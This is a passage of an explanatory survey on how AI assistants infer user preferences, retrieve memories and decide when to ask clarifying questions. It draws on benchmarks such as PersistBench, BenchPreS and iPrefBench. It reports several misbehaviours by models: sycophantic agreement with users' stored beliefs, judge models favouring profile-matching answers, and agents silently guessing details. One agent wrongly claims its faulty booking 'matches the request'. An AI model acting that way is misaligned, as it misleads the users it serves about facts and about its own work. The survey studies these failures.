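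Many of the errors came from reading too much into one part of a person's life, such as a hobby or a recent purchase. One participant said, "The emails I get on this account are not representative of my life."

In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) recorded a month of phone use by 20 people and trained a model to predict what each would do next. The training needed no ratings from users, because the researchers could compare each prediction with what the person did. Another model rated 17% of the predictions as a good match for the user's behaviour, and 26% of the most confident ones. That is impressive given the thousands of things a person might do next on a phone, but an agent acting on its most confident predictions would still be acting on a poor one about three times in four.

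Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, tried to infer the motives behind users' actions. Their example is a student who has ChatGPT do her homework although she wants to learn the subject. A system that models only her actions would offer to do more of her homework. Their system combines observations from different days and settings into explanations of the user's behaviour, then combines those explanations into broader ones.

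On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated these explanations much deeper on average than a GUM's statements (1.17 compared with −0.37) but somewhat less accurate (1.30 compared with 1.72). The model's inferences depend heavily on which observations it combines. For example, someone who takes on a lot of administrative work may seem overcommitted if they also volunteer for extra duties, or may seem to be procrastinating if they have important tasks unfinished.

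### What behaviour cannot settle

This ambiguity is not just a matter of having too little data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's habits, biases and mistakes. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the person's behaviour, π:

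p(R) = π

An observer sees only a person's behaviour, π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

Someone who eats at the same trattoria every Thursday may love it and choose well, may have no preference and go out of habit, or may even dislike it and have a perverse tendency to choose what they like least. All three explanations predict the same dinner next Thursday, so no number of further bookings can distinguish between them.

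Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations wouldn't eliminate the perverse explanation, even though it is absurd. It reverses both the person's tastes and their way of choosing, which adds only two minus signs to the sensible explanation, so it is about as simple. Explaining the behaviour as pure habit is simpler still, because it doesn't require any tastes. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the proof, since the length of an explanation depends on the language used to write it.

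An assistant that acts on a user's behalf needs to know why the user keeps returning to the same trattoria, even though it could predict the next booking without knowing. Someone who loves the trattoria wants a table there, while someone who goes out of habit might welcome a suggestion. To tell them apart, the system needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which it cannot get from behaviour alone. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and often agree on them. One is noisy choice, which works well when mistakes are random but fails when they are systematic. For example, someone who always orders a third glass of wine and always regrets it looks just like someone who enjoys it.

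Habits reflect constraints such as price as well as preferences. If a user usually goes to the cheapest of four restaurants, dinners that their employer paid for could show whether they go there for the food or to save money. A log without such dinners cannot show which. Logs also tend to omit the alternatives, including whether other restaurants were full when the user booked.

Some researchers try to recover this missing context. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs what a person saw on a web page and what else they could have chosen, then generates several competing explanations for each action. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a system that shows people, after each choice, what it would infer about their tastes and lets them confirm or edit the inference. A user could then explain that they chose a restaurant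 for its price, which is not evident from the choice alone.

People do not always choose what they say they prefer. Qiu and colleagues had 500 people state their preferences about flights and then choose between real sets of options. Many chose flights that contradicted their stated preferences, so even the ideal Bayesian assistant predicted them much less accurately than it had the simulated users. The experiment cannot show whether the statements or the choices were closer to what these people wanted.

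### When there is little history to go on

Before the system has observed any of a user's choices, the posterior is the same as the prior, so its estimate of the user's preferences comes entirely from assumptions about people in general, or about people like them, which is how stereotypes enter the calculation. Engineers call this lack of early evidence the cold start problem.

Arcanjo and colleagues studied using a language model to fill this gap. In one of their prompts, the traveller is a woman aged 39 to 54 who earns 50,000 to 100,000 Swiss francs and is commuting. The model estimates how much she would pay to save an hour of travel. The system converts the answer into a prior and updates it as she makes choices. The first estimate comes from what the model has learned about people who fit the description, not from the woman's own choices.

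The researchers tested the method on seven existing sets of choices, with 100 people from each, and compared priors with and without personal details. The table shows how often each prior predicted a person's choices correctly before the system had seen any of them:

| Choice | No prior knowledge | Model knows the task only | Model also knows personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train, maglev or car in Switzerland | 25.8% | 55.8% | 62.5% |
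| Transport in London | 21.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% |
| New car, United States | 33.6% | 56.5% | 52.3% |
| New car, China | 36.3% | 44.6% | 43.6% |
| Petrol or electric car | 48.5% | 55.9% | 53.5% |
| Beer | 35.1% | 40.6% | 48.2% |
| Credit card | 51.0% | 65.9% | 62.7% |

General knowledge of the task helped on every dataset, but adding personal details raised accuracy on three and lowered it on four. The largest gain was for transport in London, where the details included whether people had a driving licence and a car in the household, which directly affect how they can travel. For credit cards, the details were only age, gender and income, and adding them slightly lowered accuracy.

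With 100 people in each test, differences of a few points may be due to chance. But a statistical model fitted to other customers' credit card choices improved only from 74.1% to 74.5% when it was also given age, gender and income. These facts were evidently of little use for predicting which card someone would choose, yet the language model changed its predictions because of them.

A poor prior does limited harm if the system learns quickly. For transport in London, electric cars and beer, one observed choice eliminated the language model's advantage in accuracy over starting with no knowledge. By the same logic, the user's own choices should soon outweigh a stereotype.

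Inferring preferences from past behaviour requires a system to update its beliefs about the user, which the untrained models in Qiu and colleagues' experiment hardly did. With real people, those models performed well from the start because most people like cheap flights, but they did not improve after that. A traveller willing to pay more for a direct flight could keep getting recommendations for cheap flights with two stops.

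### How well models predict individuals

Predicting what a person will say or do in a new situation is the harder test of a user model. Researchers test this with digital twins, language models given a large amount of information about one real person and asked to answer questions as that person would.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises work in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave models interviews with people, then asked the models to predict those people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers divided each model's accuracy by how consistently the person answered two weeks apart. A score of 1 would mean that the model predicted the person's answers as well as their own earlier answers did. Models given interviews scored 0.83, and adding survey answers raised this to 0.86.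 Models given only demographic facts scored 0.74, so most of the accuracy was possible without any other information about the person.

A second project, Twin-2K-500, collected answers to more than 500 questions from 2,058 Americans. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the project's twins averaged 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. The twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers tested.

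Results for new kinds of question are much weaker. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.748 for twins with detailed personal information, 0.746 for twins with demographic facts alone, and 0.629 for random answers. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. Random answers score so well because the accuracy measure gives credit for near misses.

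The same work also measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins who did the same. The average was 0.197, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people (0.197 squared). High accuracy can easily occur with low correlation. If most people rate a restaurant 4 out of 5, a model that always predicts 4 will be close for nearly everyone but unable to tell any two of them apart. Detailed information did improve the correlation somewhat.

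*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from their writing, and found that many models' predictions stayed close to the population average. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) warns that a model's answers can look personal without matching what the individual would say.

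These studies used questionnaires and writing samples, so they don't directly measure how well an assistant would choose a restaurant. Predicting that someone will return to a place they have booked 18 times is easier than predicting their answer to a survey question on a new subject. The tasks are more alike when the assistant has to go beyond the record, for instance by choosing a restaurant in Singapore for someone who has only ever booked in Leeds. In such cases, the twin studies suggest that a choice can seem personal and be sensible for the average person, yet reflect little about the user.

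Giving a model more information about a person does not necessarily improve its predictions. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes an experiment with the Twin-2K-500 data in which a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, first received each person's full survey. Replacing the survey with a learned representation of which answers mattered for which predictions raised the share of exactly correct answers from 57.3% to 62.3% in one round of the survey and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another.

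## Choosing which memories should shape an answer

A store of memories affects an answer only if the system brings some of them to bear on the request. In the notation introduced earlier, this is the work of the retriever R. The usual method is similarity search, which has four steps:

1. When the system saves a memory, a program called an embedding model turns the text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
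2. When a request arrives, the same program turns it into a vector q.
3. The system compares q with the vector m of each stored memory, usually by cosine similarity.
4. The system copies the K highest-scoring memories into the language model's context, which is the text the model reads before it answers.

The formula for cosine similarity is:

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the vectors, so only their directions count. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common.

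System instructions extracted by outsiders suggest that assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually put a fixed set of memories into the context at the start of each conversation, instead of searching for relevant ones (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *PersistBench*). The language model then has to select the memories that matter.

### Why similar memories are not always relevant

Suppose a user mentions on Monday that a dentist is taking out two of their wisdom teeth on Thursday morning. On Wednesday they type, "Book dinner for tomorrow night." A friend who remembered would suggest another evening, or at least a restaurant that serves soup. But the two messages share hardly any words and no obvious topic, so the system would probably rank notes about restaurants and recipes higher and miss the remark about the dentist.

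*T-Mem* (2026) calls this a structural blind spot of similarity search, which has trouble finding memories linked to a request by a cause or a shared situation. *Madeleine* (2026) proposes keeping the similarity score and adding a second score for how closely two remarks are connected in a person's life. The system learns these connections from simulated lives, so the quality of the simulation limits how well it works.

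Memory systems also tend to miss details that users only hint at. In *CUE-Mem* (2026), people who read the full conversation histories scored about 83% on questions about such details, the same as on details that users had stated outright. Memory systems did much worse on the hints.

The opposite mistake is to use a memory that is similar to the request but irrelevant. If the store contains "User prefers quiet restaurants" and the user asks where to have dinner with friends, the note scores highly because it is about restaurants, even if the user wanted quiet only for one evening with their mother. *Memadapter* (2026) describes a benchmark that distinguishes memories that are related to the request from those that should decide the answer.

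Always retrieving the top K memories brings in more irrelevant ones, since the system returns K memories even when nothing in the store is useful. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people judge answers based on their own memories, lists the nine memories its system retrieved for one real question, in which a user asked whether to watch "them" all at once or over several evenings. One mentioned a trilogy of Spider-Man films, which was probably what "them" meant. Another said that the user "frequently watches promotions", which is about shopping, and a third was about a cricket match. The system seems to have retrieved all three because of the word "watch".

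### Over-personalisation

Over-personalisation means using information about a user when the current request does not call for it. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) points out that an agent may remember the right thing and still use it too often, too explicitly or in the wrong setting.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem into three types. Irrelevance means bringing up personal details unrelated to the question. Repetition means giving nearly the same answer to different questions because the same memories keep coming up. Sycophancy means agreeing with the user even when this makes the answer less accurate.

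Their benchmark has 1,700 questions based on long conversations involving 20 speakers. Some questions are far from anything the user has talked about, as when a keen cook asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS. Others, which the researchers call baiting, only seem to relate to the user's life. For example, an algorithm engineer asks for fun things to do with a visiting six-year-old nephew. An answer full of coding games would confuse the engineer's interests with the child's.

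Hu and colleagues tested six language models without memory and with each of four memory systems. Adding memory lowered every model's score by 26.2% to 61.1% relative to its score without memory. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini and its scores on LoCoMo, a test of how well a system recalls past conversations. Higher is better in both columns.

| Memory system | Avoiding over-personalisation | Recall |
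|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | – |
| Plain similarity search | 56.0 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 46.3 | 6.1 |
| MemU | 40.5 | 56.8 |
| MemOS | 41.9 | 77.9 |

MemOS recalled much more than plain similarity search but also over-personalised more. Mem0 over-personalised despite recalling so little that the setup may be partly responsible for its low score. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 without memory, 77.6 with plain similarity search and 38.0 with MemU.

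The researchers found two causes. The memory systems retrieved entries even for unrelated questions, and the language models then gave those entries more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Attention is the weight a model gives each piece of text as it writes, but it is only a rough guide to what influenced the answer.

The size of the drop partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions. Reviewers kept a question only if the answer with memory seemed inappropriate next to the answer without it. The scores therefore measure how badly these systems handle questions that invite over-personalisation, not how often it happens in ordinary use. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model.

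### Memories that cross into unrelated subjects

PersistBench tests for what Pulipaka and colleagues call cross-domain leakage, in which a memory from one part of a user's life affects an answer about another part where it is irrelevant. Leakage was worst when memories of education and formative experiences affected answers to health questions. For instance, an assistant might bring a user's unhappy time at school into an answer about headaches.

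The benchmark has 500 test cases, each with a question and between 4 and 16 memories. In 200 cases the model should ignore memories about other subjects, and in another 200 it should not let the user's stored beliefs sway a factual answer. In the remaining 100 the model should use a helpful memory. These cases matter because a model could avoid every misuse by ignoring memory altogether.

Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for leakage and about 97% for sycophancy. It was 16.5% for the cases in which the model should have used a memory. The models varied widely:

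| Model | Leaked an unrelated memory | Failed to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 86.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 91.0% | 12.0% |

GPT-4o leaked little, but it also failed to use helpful memories more than half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on both measures, so a model can restrain its use of memory and still use it when it helps. Across all 18 models, the two failure rates were only weakly related.

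The leakage rates are high partly by design. A program created the cases by generating many variations of each question and its memories and favouring those that made three other models fail. People then checked that every case was realistic. A model also failed a case if even one of its three answers was bad. If each answer independently had a 22% chance of being bad, the failure rate would be about 53%. But the leakage does come from the particular memories, because failure rates fell by a factor of 2 to 12 when the researchers swapped memories at random between cases.

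### Personal preferences in messages to other people

A user's preference can also be wrong for text that someone else will read. A user who likes jokes and emojis in their own chats probably doesn't want them in a letter to a bank. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognize such cases.

The researchers invented ten users, each with about 152 facts and preferences in memory. Five of these were preferences about how the assistant should write: its role, style, tone, use of markers such as emojis, and nickname for the user. The models then wrote messages for 39 formal situations, such as applying to a loan officer or explaining a tax discrepancy, giving 1,950 combinations of user, situation and preference. Three annotators decided beforehand whether each preference belonged in each message, and the researchers dropped any preference the annotators disagreed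 about.

The ten models applied preferences they should have left out in 38% to 86% of cases. One loan application addressed the officer as "Financial Wizard", and a message to an insurance agent introduced the customer as "Rambo". Another model wrote up the details of a legal dispute as a school newsletter.

When Yoon and colleagues asked the models to list the user's preferences, all ten recalled every one, but they still applied many that didn't suit the message. Gemini 3 Pro hardly distinguished between the two kinds, applying 88.7% of the suitable preferences and 86.5% of the unsuitable ones. GPT-5.2 applied 87.3% of the suitable preferences and 41.0% of the unsuitable ones. Mistral 7B, a small model, applied the smallest share of unsuitable preferences, 38.5%, but also applied only half of the suitable ones. Switching on step-by-step reasoning in two models made them apply more preferences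 of both kinds.

Yoon and colleagues suggest that training may reward models for following preferences without teaching them when to hold back. But when the researchers told the models to include only preferences appropriate to the task, Gemini 3 Pro's misuse rate fell from 86.5% to 12.8%, while its use of suitable preferences fell by less than four percentage points. GPT-5.2's misuse rate fell only to 21.5%. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that models treat a stored preference as a standing instruction by default, even though a note that someone likes a humorous tone doesn't show that they want it in letters to their bank.

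The invented preferences are unusually colourful, and few people would ask their assistant to write like a comedian. A less noticeable preference, such as one for short and blunt replies, could do more damage in practice because the user might miss its effect on a draft before sending it.

### Whether users want their memories used

In these benchmarks, researchers or automated judges decide when a memory is out of place, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked the users themselves. Its 87 participants had ChatGPT write a profile of them from their past conversations and collect their recent questions. They then added events from the past month. For each question, the researchers retrieved nine memories and had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 write two answers, one with the memories and one without. The participants compared the unlabeled answers side by side.

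The researchers also varied how strongly they told the models to personalise. The cautious instructions allowed a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer, the ordinary ones allowed it where relevant and appropriate, and the aggressive ones encouraged it whenever possible. The results come from 821 judgments:

| Condition | Preferred answer with memory | Preferred answer without | About the same |
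|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious instructions | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary instructions | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive instructions | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary, GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Ordinary, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| Ordinary, Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |

Under ordinary instructions, the average result was close to even, but the models differed widely. People preferred the answers with memory from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, and strongly disliked those from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Whether memory helped depended on how the model worked it into the answer. Pushing the models to personalise more made the results worse.

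From 100 pairs of answers per person, the researchers showed only the 15 in which a language model judged that memory had made the largest difference. These figures therefore do not describe everyday use, where memory may barely change the answers to many questions. The selection makes the result more striking, because personalisation had the most potential to help in these cases.

People's judgments were also somewhat unstable. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer as before 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% where they had originally found one answer much better and 58.6% where they had found it only slightly better. The three-point gap between 38.7% and 41.9% is therefore too small to mean much, but the gap of nearly 15 points under aggressive instructions is harder to dismiss.

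Some of the preferences may have had little to do with memory. When the researchers trained a model to predict people's choices, the two strongest predictors that someone would prefer the answer with memory were its having more headings and being longer than the other answer, followed by the relevance of the memories. People were less likely to prefer an answer that assumed more about the user than the question supported.

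One participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next afternoon. The answer with memory scheduled the main session for noon because the participant's profile listed that as their most productive time. This seems a sensible use of a relevant memory, yet the participant much preferred the other answer. They gave no reason, but the other answer was also more detailed and included a final check the next morning.

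Automatic judges chose answers with memory much more often than users did. These judges are language models that companies and researchers often use to compare answers and to train new models. On the 291 pairs for which people had a clear preference, people chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2, judging with access to the memories, chose it 67.2% of the time, and Skywork, a model built to score answers, chose it 81.1% of the time. Neither predicted people's choices well. GPT-5.2 was right in 58.1% of cases and Skywork in 52.9%, while always picking the answer without memory would have been right in 55.0%.

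When the researchers withheld the memories from Skywork, it chose the answer with memory only 19.6% of the time, so it had apparently been favoring answers that matched the profile it was given. The participants already knew their own tastes, so they had less reason to be impressed when an answer mentioned them.

### A narrower range of answers

Memory can reduce the variety of answers a user is offered, even when each personalised answer is acceptable. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this in *MemBubble*, using 1,000 preferences from real chatbot conversations. For each preference, they wrote an open question on the same subject but in a different situation. For example, if someone preferred Python for one kind of program, the question would ask for a programming language for another kind, where Python would be one of several reasonable answers.

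Each model answered every question ten times. Another model grouped answers that amounted to the same thing, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of answers in group j. If ten restaurant suggestions include five places twice each, the entropy is 2.3 bits. If nine are for the same place, it is 0.47 bits, and if all ten are, it is zero.

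Across six models and five memory systems, entropy was 34.1% lower on average with memory than without it. With memory, all ten answers were effectively the same in about 34% of cases, compared with 6% without. GPT-6 Sol showed the largest average drop of the six models, so the effect was not limited to old or weak models. Asking for more varied answers, raising the randomness of the output and retrieving more memories did not close the gap.

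Giving the models the full conversation history had almost no effect on variety, on average. Entropy was 34.7% lower with the memory systems than with the full history, although both contained the same preference. A likely explanation is that the preference was one remark among dozens of unrelated conversations in the history, whereas the memory system turned it into a short statement and placed it next to the question. If so, recording a remark as a preference gives it more weight than the user gave it.

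Less variety is sometimes fine. Someone who writes everything in Python probably wants Python again, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that whether a preference applies in a particular case is debatable. But a user who asks for ideas usually wants more than the one they already had. If an assistant has stored a note about quiet restaurants, it could keep suggesting the same few quiet places when the user asks for somewhere new to eat, and the user would never see the alternatives.

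### Attempts to reduce misuse

Similarity to the request is not a good measure of a memory's relevance. Pulipaka and colleagues tested retrieving only memories above a similarity threshold and found no threshold that kept the useful memories and excluded the rest. Raising it from 0 to 0.6 cut leakage from 50% to zero, but only because the system retrieved almost no memories, and failures to use helpful ones rose from 20% to 97%. Having a separate language model choose the memories worked better, reducing leakage from 50% to 31% while failures to use helpful memories rose from 19% to 27%.

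In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept every memory and changed only the layout. The model received the memories under headings such as health, finance, employment and housing, instead of in one long list. A language model sorted them, and in the most successful version it could add a heading if none of the eleven standard ones fitted.

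In tests of seven models on PersistBench, this version reduced leakage by 8.8 percentage points on average, from 56.2%. Failures to use helpful memories also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%. That is a good result for an easy change, though most of the leakage remained. Sycophancy stayed at around 95%. Telling the models to ignore memories unless they were clearly necessary cut leakage to 28.1%, but raised failures to use helpful memories to 31.6%.

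Headings help most when a memory clearly belongs to one subject and the question to another. Many memories don't clearly belong to one subject, and the sorting model put a large share of them under "personal", which covered hobbies, tastes and lifestyle. Headings also can't exclude a memory that fits the subject but not the occasion. "User prefers quiet restaurants" would be filed with every other note about eating out, so a model searching that heading for help with dinner would still find it. To rule it out, the system would need to know why the user wanted a quiet restaurant and on what occasion, which the writer of the memory may have left out.

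### Testing for restraint as well as recall

Much of the progress in AI memory is on benchmarks such as LoCoMo, LongMemEval and PersonaMem, which test whether a system can recover information from past conversations and apply it. OpenAI's published scores for recalling facts and following preferences measure similar abilities. The BenchPreS results show that such scores can miss large differences in how often models misapply preferences. All ten models would have received full marks on a test of recall. Gemini 3 Pro would have scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2 on a test of adherence, by 88.7% to 87.3%, even though it misapplied preferences more than twice as often.

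A company that uses only these measures to improve its product has no reason to fix over-personalisation and may make it worse. Automatic judges add to the risk, because a model trained to score well with them would learn to mention the user's profile more often than users like.

A better test would include both requests that depend on a memory and requests for which the right answer ignores a tempting one. Some newer benchmarks do this. *MemCalib* (2026), for example, compares how much each memory influenced an answer with how much it should have, and scores overuse and underuse separately. *PairPref* (2026) is likewise based on the view that being on the right topic is not enough to justify using a memory. Companies could also ask users to compare personalised answers with answers written without memory, as the study of 87 people did.

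Both halves of such a test are necessary, because a system can look restrained when it has failed to find anything. *CUE-Mem* includes questions with misleading options that a system may choose if it relies on memories that don't support them. GPT-5.4-mini correctly declined to answer 38.1% of these questions when the relevant details were explicit in the history, and 80.2% when they were only implied. *CUE-Mem* attributes the higher rate to the model missing the implied details, which left it with less to misuse.

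## Deciding when to infer and when to ask

Even when an assistant has found the right memories, they rarely settle every detail of a request. For the rest, it can act on its best guess, which may be wrong, or ask the user, which takes their time and attention.

Let p be the probability that the best guess is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of a question to the user. Guessing costs nothing if the guess is right and L if it is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − p)L. A question costs c whatever the answer, and a correct answer removes the risk of a mistake. The assistant should therefore ask when:

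(1 − p)L > c

This is the same as asking whenever p is below 1 − c/L.

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derived a more general version for his scheduling program LookOut, which could also do nothing. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected value of each option is:

p × (value if the user wants the service) + (1 − p) × (value if the user does not)

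Plotted against p, the expected value of each option is a straight line, and the best option at any p is the one with the highest line. Usually, doing nothing is best when p is low, asking when p is in the middle, and acting when p is high. In the dinner example, the user has requested a booking, which rules out doing nothing. The dinner rule then follows if a right booking is worth 0, a wrong one −L and a question −c.

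Suppose a question costs 1 and a wrong booking costs 5. The log of 20 past dinners gave a probability of 0.84 for the trattoria and 0.38 for a party of two. The third row of the table assumes that the restaurant takes a non-refundable deposit, which raises the loss to 20:

| Detail | p | L | (1 − p)L | Decision when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | 0.84 | 5 | 0.8 | Infer |
| Party size | 0.38 | 5 | 3.1 | Ask |
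| Restaurant, with deposit | 0.84 | 20 | 3.2 | Ask |

The evidence about the restaurant is the same in the first and third rows, but the deposit raises the threshold for acting from 0.8 to 0.95. A system that always asks when its confidence is below a fixed level would get one of these cases wrong. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument against fixed thresholds. In its experiments, models weighed the expected benefit of each question against the burden of asking it, in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, though the models tested (GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are now old.

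### What a question is worth

The simple rule assumes that one question settles the matter. Dong and colleagues use a more general version, in which a question's value is the expected improvement in the final decision, averaged over the possible answers. The assistant subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value and asks the question with the highest result. It acts once no question's value exceeds its penalty.

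The wording of a question therefore affects its value. In the dinner example, "How many people?" is worth 3.1 because it removes the whole expected loss. "Is it just the two of you?" reveals the party size only if the answer is yes. If the next most likely party size has a probability of 0.25, the assistant would guess that size after a no, and the remaining expected loss would be (0.62 − 0.25) × 5, or about 1.9. The yes-or-no question is therefore worth only about 1.2.

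A question is useless if its answer could not change anything. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states this condition in terms of the agent's beliefs, its permissions and the quality of its options. Asking where the user wants to sit is pointless if the restaurant has one free table. "Shall I pay the deposit?" can be worth asking even when the agent is sure of the answer, because a yes gives it permission.

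The burden of asking also changes when an assistant has several questions. The restaurant alone doesn't justify an interruption, since 0.8 is less than 1. But if the assistant has to ask about the party size anyway, adding "and is the trattoria all right?" might add only 0.3 to the burden, so it is worth asking. An answer that helps with later bookings is also worth more than the rule accounts for. Learning that the user is tired of the trattoria would prevent several mistakes, whereas learning that tomorrow's party is four people helps only once.

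There is no agreed way to measure c. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) bases it on the number of words in the question and the answer, but messages under a set length add nothing to it. Horvitz instead stressed attention, arguing that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should need more confidence before acting. LookOut also let users set their own thresholds for asking and acting.

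Asking is even more disruptive when one person oversees many agents, because each question can delay the others. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can ask, search old records, or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user's messages mention how many friends are coming, and each search has a 50% chance of finding the number if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failed search and 14% after two, so the case for asking grows stronger. An agent with other work to do can sometimes gain by asking early, since the user can answer while it works. If it finds the number before the user replies, it can withdraw the question.

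### What the rule depends on

The rule works only if p is accurate. If an assistant is 95% confident that the user wants the trattoria, it calculates an expected loss of 1.0 even with the deposit and has no reason to ask. If the true probability is 0.84, the expected loss is actually 3.2. The probabilities therefore have to be calibrated, meaning that guesses made with 84% confidence are right 84% of the time. Language models' probabilities sometimes aren't. Even a correct calculation can use the wrong evidence. Counting only Saturday dinners lowered the trattoria's probability to 0.13, which would make asking clearly better.

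The assistant also has to notice that there is a choice to make. Booking apps often fill in a party of two and a free time slot. An agent that accepts both defaults has made two decisions without estimating p for either, so changing L or c would not lead it to ask.

### Testing whether agents know what to ask

iPrefBench, published by Ning and colleagues in October 2026, tests both abilities. It has 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone, and agents receive Jordan Avery's full activity log. On average, a task leaves open about two inferable details and 0.89 ask-only details. The agent can put questions to a simulated user, a language model that knows the missing details but reveals each one only if the agent asks for it.

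Human reviewers checked the source of every missing detail. When an agent could learn a detail only by asking the user, the reviewers also chose a value that differed from the app's default where possible, so that the agent couldn't succeed by leaving the form unchanged.

The researchers score questions in two ways:

Recall = Σ|Eₜ| / Σ|Aₜ|

Precision = Σ|Eₜ| / Σ|Qₜ|

For each task t, Aₜ is the set of ask-only details, Eₜ is the set of ask-only details the agent asked about, and Qₜ contains every separate request for information, including repeats. The sums run over all tasks. Suppose a user asks an agent to book "my usual restaurant" and the agent replies, "Which restaurant, and for how many?" The ask-only details are the party size and the time. The agent asked about only the party size, so its recall is 50%. Its precision is also 50%, because one of its two requests was for the restaurant,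 which was already in the log.

The table gives the results in percent. A task counts as a success only if the agent gets every action and every detail right.

| Agent | Task success | Actions completed | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7 | 91.6 | 76.3 | 51.3 | 44.2 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2 | 83.1 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
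| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2 | 78.6 | 69.2 | 40.1 | 23.9 | 77.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2 | 85.8 | 73.0 | 39.3 | 15.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5 | 77.6 | 67.8 | 33.2 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0 | 79.6 | 67.5 | 21.1 | 10.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2 | 77.5 | 62.1 | 29.4 | 21.2 | 70.6 |

Claude Opus 5 completed 91.6% of the required actions, such as making a reservation, but fewer than half of its tasks ended with the result the user wanted. It asked for about 44% of the details it could learn only by asking the user, while every other agent asked for less than 26%. Kimi K3 asked for only 16% of these details but got 39% right, so many of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

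The agents had difficulty recognising when they needed to ask a question, but the questions they did ask were clear. Every agent scored at least 94% on whether its questions were specific and answerable, and whether they listed the options when there were only a few.

### Four ways to get a detail wrong

Ning and colleagues read through every failed attempt by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, 175 in all. At least 84% of each model's failures involved a wrong personal detail. The researchers sorted these errors by whether the detail was ask-only or inferable, and by whether the agent had noticed that it was open:

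| | Agent did not notice the choice | Agent noticed but chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Ask-only detail | Silent default | Silent guess |
| Inferable detail | Missed inference | Wrong inference |

In a silent default, the agent accepts whatever the app has filled in. One agent, asked to book a round trip for "a few days coming up", used the app's preset dates without considering that the user might have others in mind.

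A silent guess occurs when the agent recognizes that information is missing and makes it up. For example, Jordan requested a ride "with friends", and the agent assumed a group of at most four. There were five people, so the car was one seat short. In Qwen's written reasoning, the option of asking often appeared before the final guess.

The agent missed an inference when Jordan asked for a table for dinner the next night, somewhere nice and Japanese. The log showed that Jordan always chose where to sit and preferred the bar at this kind of restaurant, but the agent never considered seating. It also accepted the app's party size of two and the first free slot, at 7:00, when Jordan wanted a table for three at 7:30. The booking matched the words Jordan had used, and the agent noted before confirming that "Everything matches the request".

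In the example of a wrong inference, a user named Jordan asked the agent to record "my usual morning workout". The agent found many morning runs in the log and started recording a run, but Jordan had switched to cycling in the past month.

### When the past is a poor guide

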